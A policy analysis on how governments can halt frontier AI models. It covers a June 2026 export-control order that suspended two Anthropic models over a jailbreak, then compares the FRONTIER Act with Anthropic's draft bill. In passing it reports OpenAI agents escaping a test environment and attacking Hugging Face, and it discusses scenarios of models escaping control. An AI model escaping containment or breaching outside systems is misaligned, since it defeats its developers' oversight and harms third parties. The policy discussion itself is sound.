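In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores don't prove that they broke their commitments, but outsiders can't check whether they kept them.

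Despite its high score, OpenAI also later broke its promise to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. Anthropic promised to stop training but withdrew the promise before having to act on it, and OpenAI's evaluators received much less access than Altman had promised. Keeping each promise would have required the company to give up time, money or secrecy, and nobody outside the company could force it to do so.

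A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, and investors can sue a listed company such as Anthropic if it lies to them about having an auditor. The 2019 Facebook settlement shows the difference an enforceable order can make. It required an outside assessor and an independent board committee whose members could be removed only by a supermajority of shareholders. Zuckerberg also had to certify the company's compliance personally every quarter, and a false certificate could expose him to civil or criminal penalties.

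## Whether a government can halt a model

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, but none of those laws lets an official switch off a model. On 12 June 2026, however, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The government used its power over exports to issue the order and withdrew it on 30 June. Members of Congress have since proposed a power to halt models that is designed for AI, and so has Anthropic.

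### The June order

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept using them, but Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality, as ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains, so it cut off access for everyone.

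The United States mostly uses export controls to keep weapons technology and advanced chips from rival countries. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require it to get a licence before exporting a sensitive product. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement could cover sharing it with a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

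Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. The order's legal basis was less certain than it would be for a shipment of chips, because the department had generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. But Anthropic could not easily have challenged the order in court on that point, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies.

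Officials did not explain in the letter what worried them. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown them a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In the version Anthropic reviewed, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the government had described this jailbreak only verbally, and that nobody had told the company of a more serious one. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a flaw in its product.

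Anthropic also objected to the standard. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier AI company could release anything new. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

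On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", CNA reports. No American law required a company to get such approval before releasing a model.

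By the end of June the government had also influenced an OpenAI release, this time with a request. OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he did not like "the government picking the customers". He had a commercial reason to complain, but a safety test is supposed to establish whether a model is dangerous, not to determine which businesses get a valuable tool before their competitors, as a list of approved customers does.

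The June order shows that the government can take a model off the market within hours, against the company's wishes and without persuading a judge. It is much weaker evidence that the government could halt a model's development, because Anthropic could have kept training a successor with American staff. An order like this would also have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI and had no foreign customers.

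Because the government published no criteria, other developers could not tell which flaws would lead to another order, and outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on a real danger or on a grudge. The same administration had announced in February that it was cutting Anthropic off from Pentagon contracts. Nothing public shows that the earlier dispute influenced the June order, but it is hard to rule out.

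The government may also have focused on the wrong company. OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape from a test environment in late May and received a second alert on 27 June, while Fable was still offline. There is no public sign that officials knew about either. A government can't act on incidents it doesn't know about, so its power to halt a model depends heavily on how much companies are required to report.

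### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, just after the Hugging Face attack became public.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. He would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but he could skip this if there was no time. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and rule within 30 days of the request. No court could review the order during this period unless the company claimed that the law itself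 was unconstitutional.

To keep the model halted, the Secretary would then have to issue a final order with written reasons. The order would last 90 days, and he could renew it if he made a new finding each time. The company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order only if it was unreasonable or unlawful. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

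A company that disobeyed an order could be fined $10 million a day, or about two hours of Anthropic's revenue. But anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years, which would probably worry an executive much more than the fine.

The bill is weaker on getting information to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that only outside evaluators at about five of the largest developers would have to refer an imminent danger to him, and they would have 72 hours to do so. Smaller developers would have to report incidents to a new official in his department, but that official would have no duty to pass the reports on, no power to demand documents and, so far, no budget.

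Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a copy. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model and could not do so himself, even if he was convinced it was about to cause a disaster, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The table combines that account with Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Wiblin's criticism of the draft.

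| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Secretary's request |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Sources of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
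| What the Secretary must show | That the risk is "present or impending" | The same, plus how and when the harm could happen and that no milder measure would work |
| How the judge treats his view | Overturns it only if unreasonable or unlawful | Gives it no special weight |
| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 45 days at a time |
| Reaches training and internal use | Yes | Yes |

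Anthropic's draft is stronger in a few respects. It would protect whistleblowers, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the House bill for giving them no way to report a violation. Anthropic's draft would also require companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gets into outside systems.

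Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before companies can sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, on a bill whose text was not yet public. Semafor quotes Cruz as saying it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

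### A 10% chance of catastrophe next year

Suppose independent evaluators conclude that a model still in training has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, most likely by escaping its developer's control. They can't say exactly how or when.

Under existing law, the Commerce Department could issue an export order the same day without publishing any proof, but the company could continue the training with American staff. A state attorney general could ask a court to stop the training. In a similar request, eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But a court could take months to decide, and no AI statute specifies how much risk is too much.

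Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluators would refer the model to the Secretary only if they also thought its risks outweighed its benefits, which is how the bill defines an unacceptable risk. A model with a 10% chance of killing 100 people would cause 10 expected deaths, but it might save more people than that by helping doctors. If it had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be 800 million, which no plausible benefit could outweigh.

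The Secretary could act without making that comparison, but he would have to show that the risk was imminent. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the required scale, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a 10% risk that exists today even if the harm would come next year. The company could reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" exclude almost nothing. If the Secretary used the literal reading, he could halt the training within days, and a judge might not consider the question for another six weeks. After the first 45 days, he would need a final order and three renewals to keep the model halted for a year.

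Anthropic's draft uses the same phrase, "present or impending". Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify. The Secretary would also have to explain how and when the model could cause the harm, which the evaluators in this example can't do. If he won anyway, he would need nine orders in a row to cover the year. With a 90% chance of winning each one, he would have a 39% chance of winning all nine, or a higher chance if a judge who had accepted the evidence once tended to accept it again.

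Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would probably have no effect until the company wanted to release the model. Cruz described his bill as limited to biological and nuclear threats, so it might not cover an escaped model.

### Disagreement over Anthropic's draft

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft after the leak. He said it put ideas Anthropic had advocated since June into legal language. The company had shown it to a few congressional offices, he said, and it didn't include everything the company wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard before anyone uses it. But he agreed that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody could ever use the power. He also said that the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came from California's law, and that it was probably time to reconsider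 that threshold.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought the draft was weaker overall. The draft also doesn't require the government to license auditors, and Bullock expects that without licensing they would compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least troublesome inspection.

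The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin was much angrier. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his view that the bill would protect people less than existing law does. Calvin objected that it would require the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but would not require the judge to consider the harm a halt could prevent.

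Cimino's objection matters because the right standard of proof depends on how bad the catastrophe could be. Suppose a 45-day halt costs a company the size of Anthropic half its revenue for that period, or about $2.7 billion. If the model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million, and the halt costs 27 times as much as it saves. If the potential damage is $1 trillion instead, the expected damage is $100 billion, and the halt is easily worthwhile. Both bills use the same threshold for either case. His caution makes sense for the smaller danger, but a judge should be willing to act on much thinner evidence for the larger one.

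Cimino compared the procedure in Anthropic's draft to the one for urgent dangers at work. thezvi replies that the workplace procedure is tougher, because it lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also thinks the comparison understates the danger, since an accident with a frontier model might be irreversible. He would let the government halt the model first and argue in court afterwards.

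Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but said the problem was communication. Wiblin doesn't accept that this was the main problem. He notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. That figure covers AI in general, not one model in one year, but it is still odd for a company with such a worried chief executive to propose a power that might not apply to a 10% chance of disaster.

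### Whether federal law should displace state law

Both bills include preemption, meaning federal law would displace state law. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer impose their own rules on what AI developers disclose about catastrophic risks, how outsiders audit them or which incidents they report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

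This is narrower than the preemption in the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two representatives. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow a different set of rules in each state. Cimino points out that federal law already takes precedence on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that some members of Congress won't vote for new AI rules unless the law also limits regulation. If he is right about the votes, the choice may be between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law.

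In June, Anthropic said states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong federal law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Its draft federal law is consistent with that position only if the draft is strong enough. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says it isn't. He finds it weaker than some state laws on reporting deadlines and internal use, and weaker than Anthropic's own June proposals.

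The most disputed passage in Anthropic's draft lists a state's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The list isn't connected to the clause that displaces state law, so states would keep the power under the current wording. Wiblin and Calvin both suspect that Anthropic meant to remove it. Cimino has promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. States could then require a company to have an off-switch, but Wiblin notes that Anthropic hasn't offered them the authority to make the company use it.

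The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention a state's power to halt a model. Under the act, federal officials, including the president, can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's orders, but this limit doesn't apply to states. A state court could therefore probably still order a halt, though the company would argue that the federal procedure was meant to replace such state orders.

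The Canary Institute's commentary also warns that the FRONTIER Act has no clause making its preemption of state law depend on the new federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the duty to publish safety information, for instance because it forced companies to speak, states might still be unable to enforce their own versions. Adding one sentence to the bill could prevent this.

### Abuse and neglect

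The Pentagon ban and the June order gave Anthropic good reason to fear a government that can halt models at will. Bullock says a president who dislikes a particular company could abuse the FRONTIER Act's emergency power more easily than most other parts of the bill. If a 45-day order could cost a company $2.7 billion before any judge reviewed it, the threat of one alone might be enough to win concessions unrelated to safety.

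The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against this. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days, publish final orders and lift any order once the danger had passed. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring a judge's approval before the government can act.

A government could also fail to use this power. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) raises the concern that federal officials are too friendly to AI companies. Anthropic's safeguards don't address a failure to act, because a judge can reject an unjustified request but can't make the Secretary submit a justified one. Both bills rely on the Secretary, currently Lutnick. Lau and colleagues report that in November, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced his handling of a suspected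 chip smuggler. His department says it followed proper procedure.

Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general take cases to the same federal court, which seems the simplest improvement to Anthropic's draft. A state could act if the Secretary refused, and a judge could still reject a politically motivated request from the state or the Secretary. Wiblin also sees a larger reason to leave some power with the states. The federal government already controls the armed forces and the intelligence services, and he thinks adding control of the AI companies would make it easier for a future president to seize power.

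Neither bill would clearly have prevented the June order. The FRONTIER Act would stop officials from using other laws against an imminent catastrophe, but they could say their aim was to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners. Cimino says Anthropic's draft leaves export controls in place. An official who couldn't meet the new standard of proof could therefore still send a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. To prevent that, Congress would also have to limit how the Commerce Department uses export controls on AI models.

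### After the November elections

The bills' prospects changed on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. As of 1 December, Democrats had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the next House of Representatives, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Pending bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In the autumn, Semafor said the bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. thezvi had warned that supporters of preemption would try to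 use these last weeks of Republican control, and he criticised Anthropic for circulating a suitable bill at that moment.

To pass a bill in January, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and Trump can veto it. Overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to do so. Trump has dismissed people who want to slow AI down as "negative forces". But his administration halted two models in June, so he might object less to a bill that gives his Commerce Secretary more power than to one that limits its use.

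Democrats also disagree among themselves about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them.

The states may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those attorneys general will be able to ask a court to halt a model, as eight states have already done in suits against OpenAI, unless Congress takes that power away.
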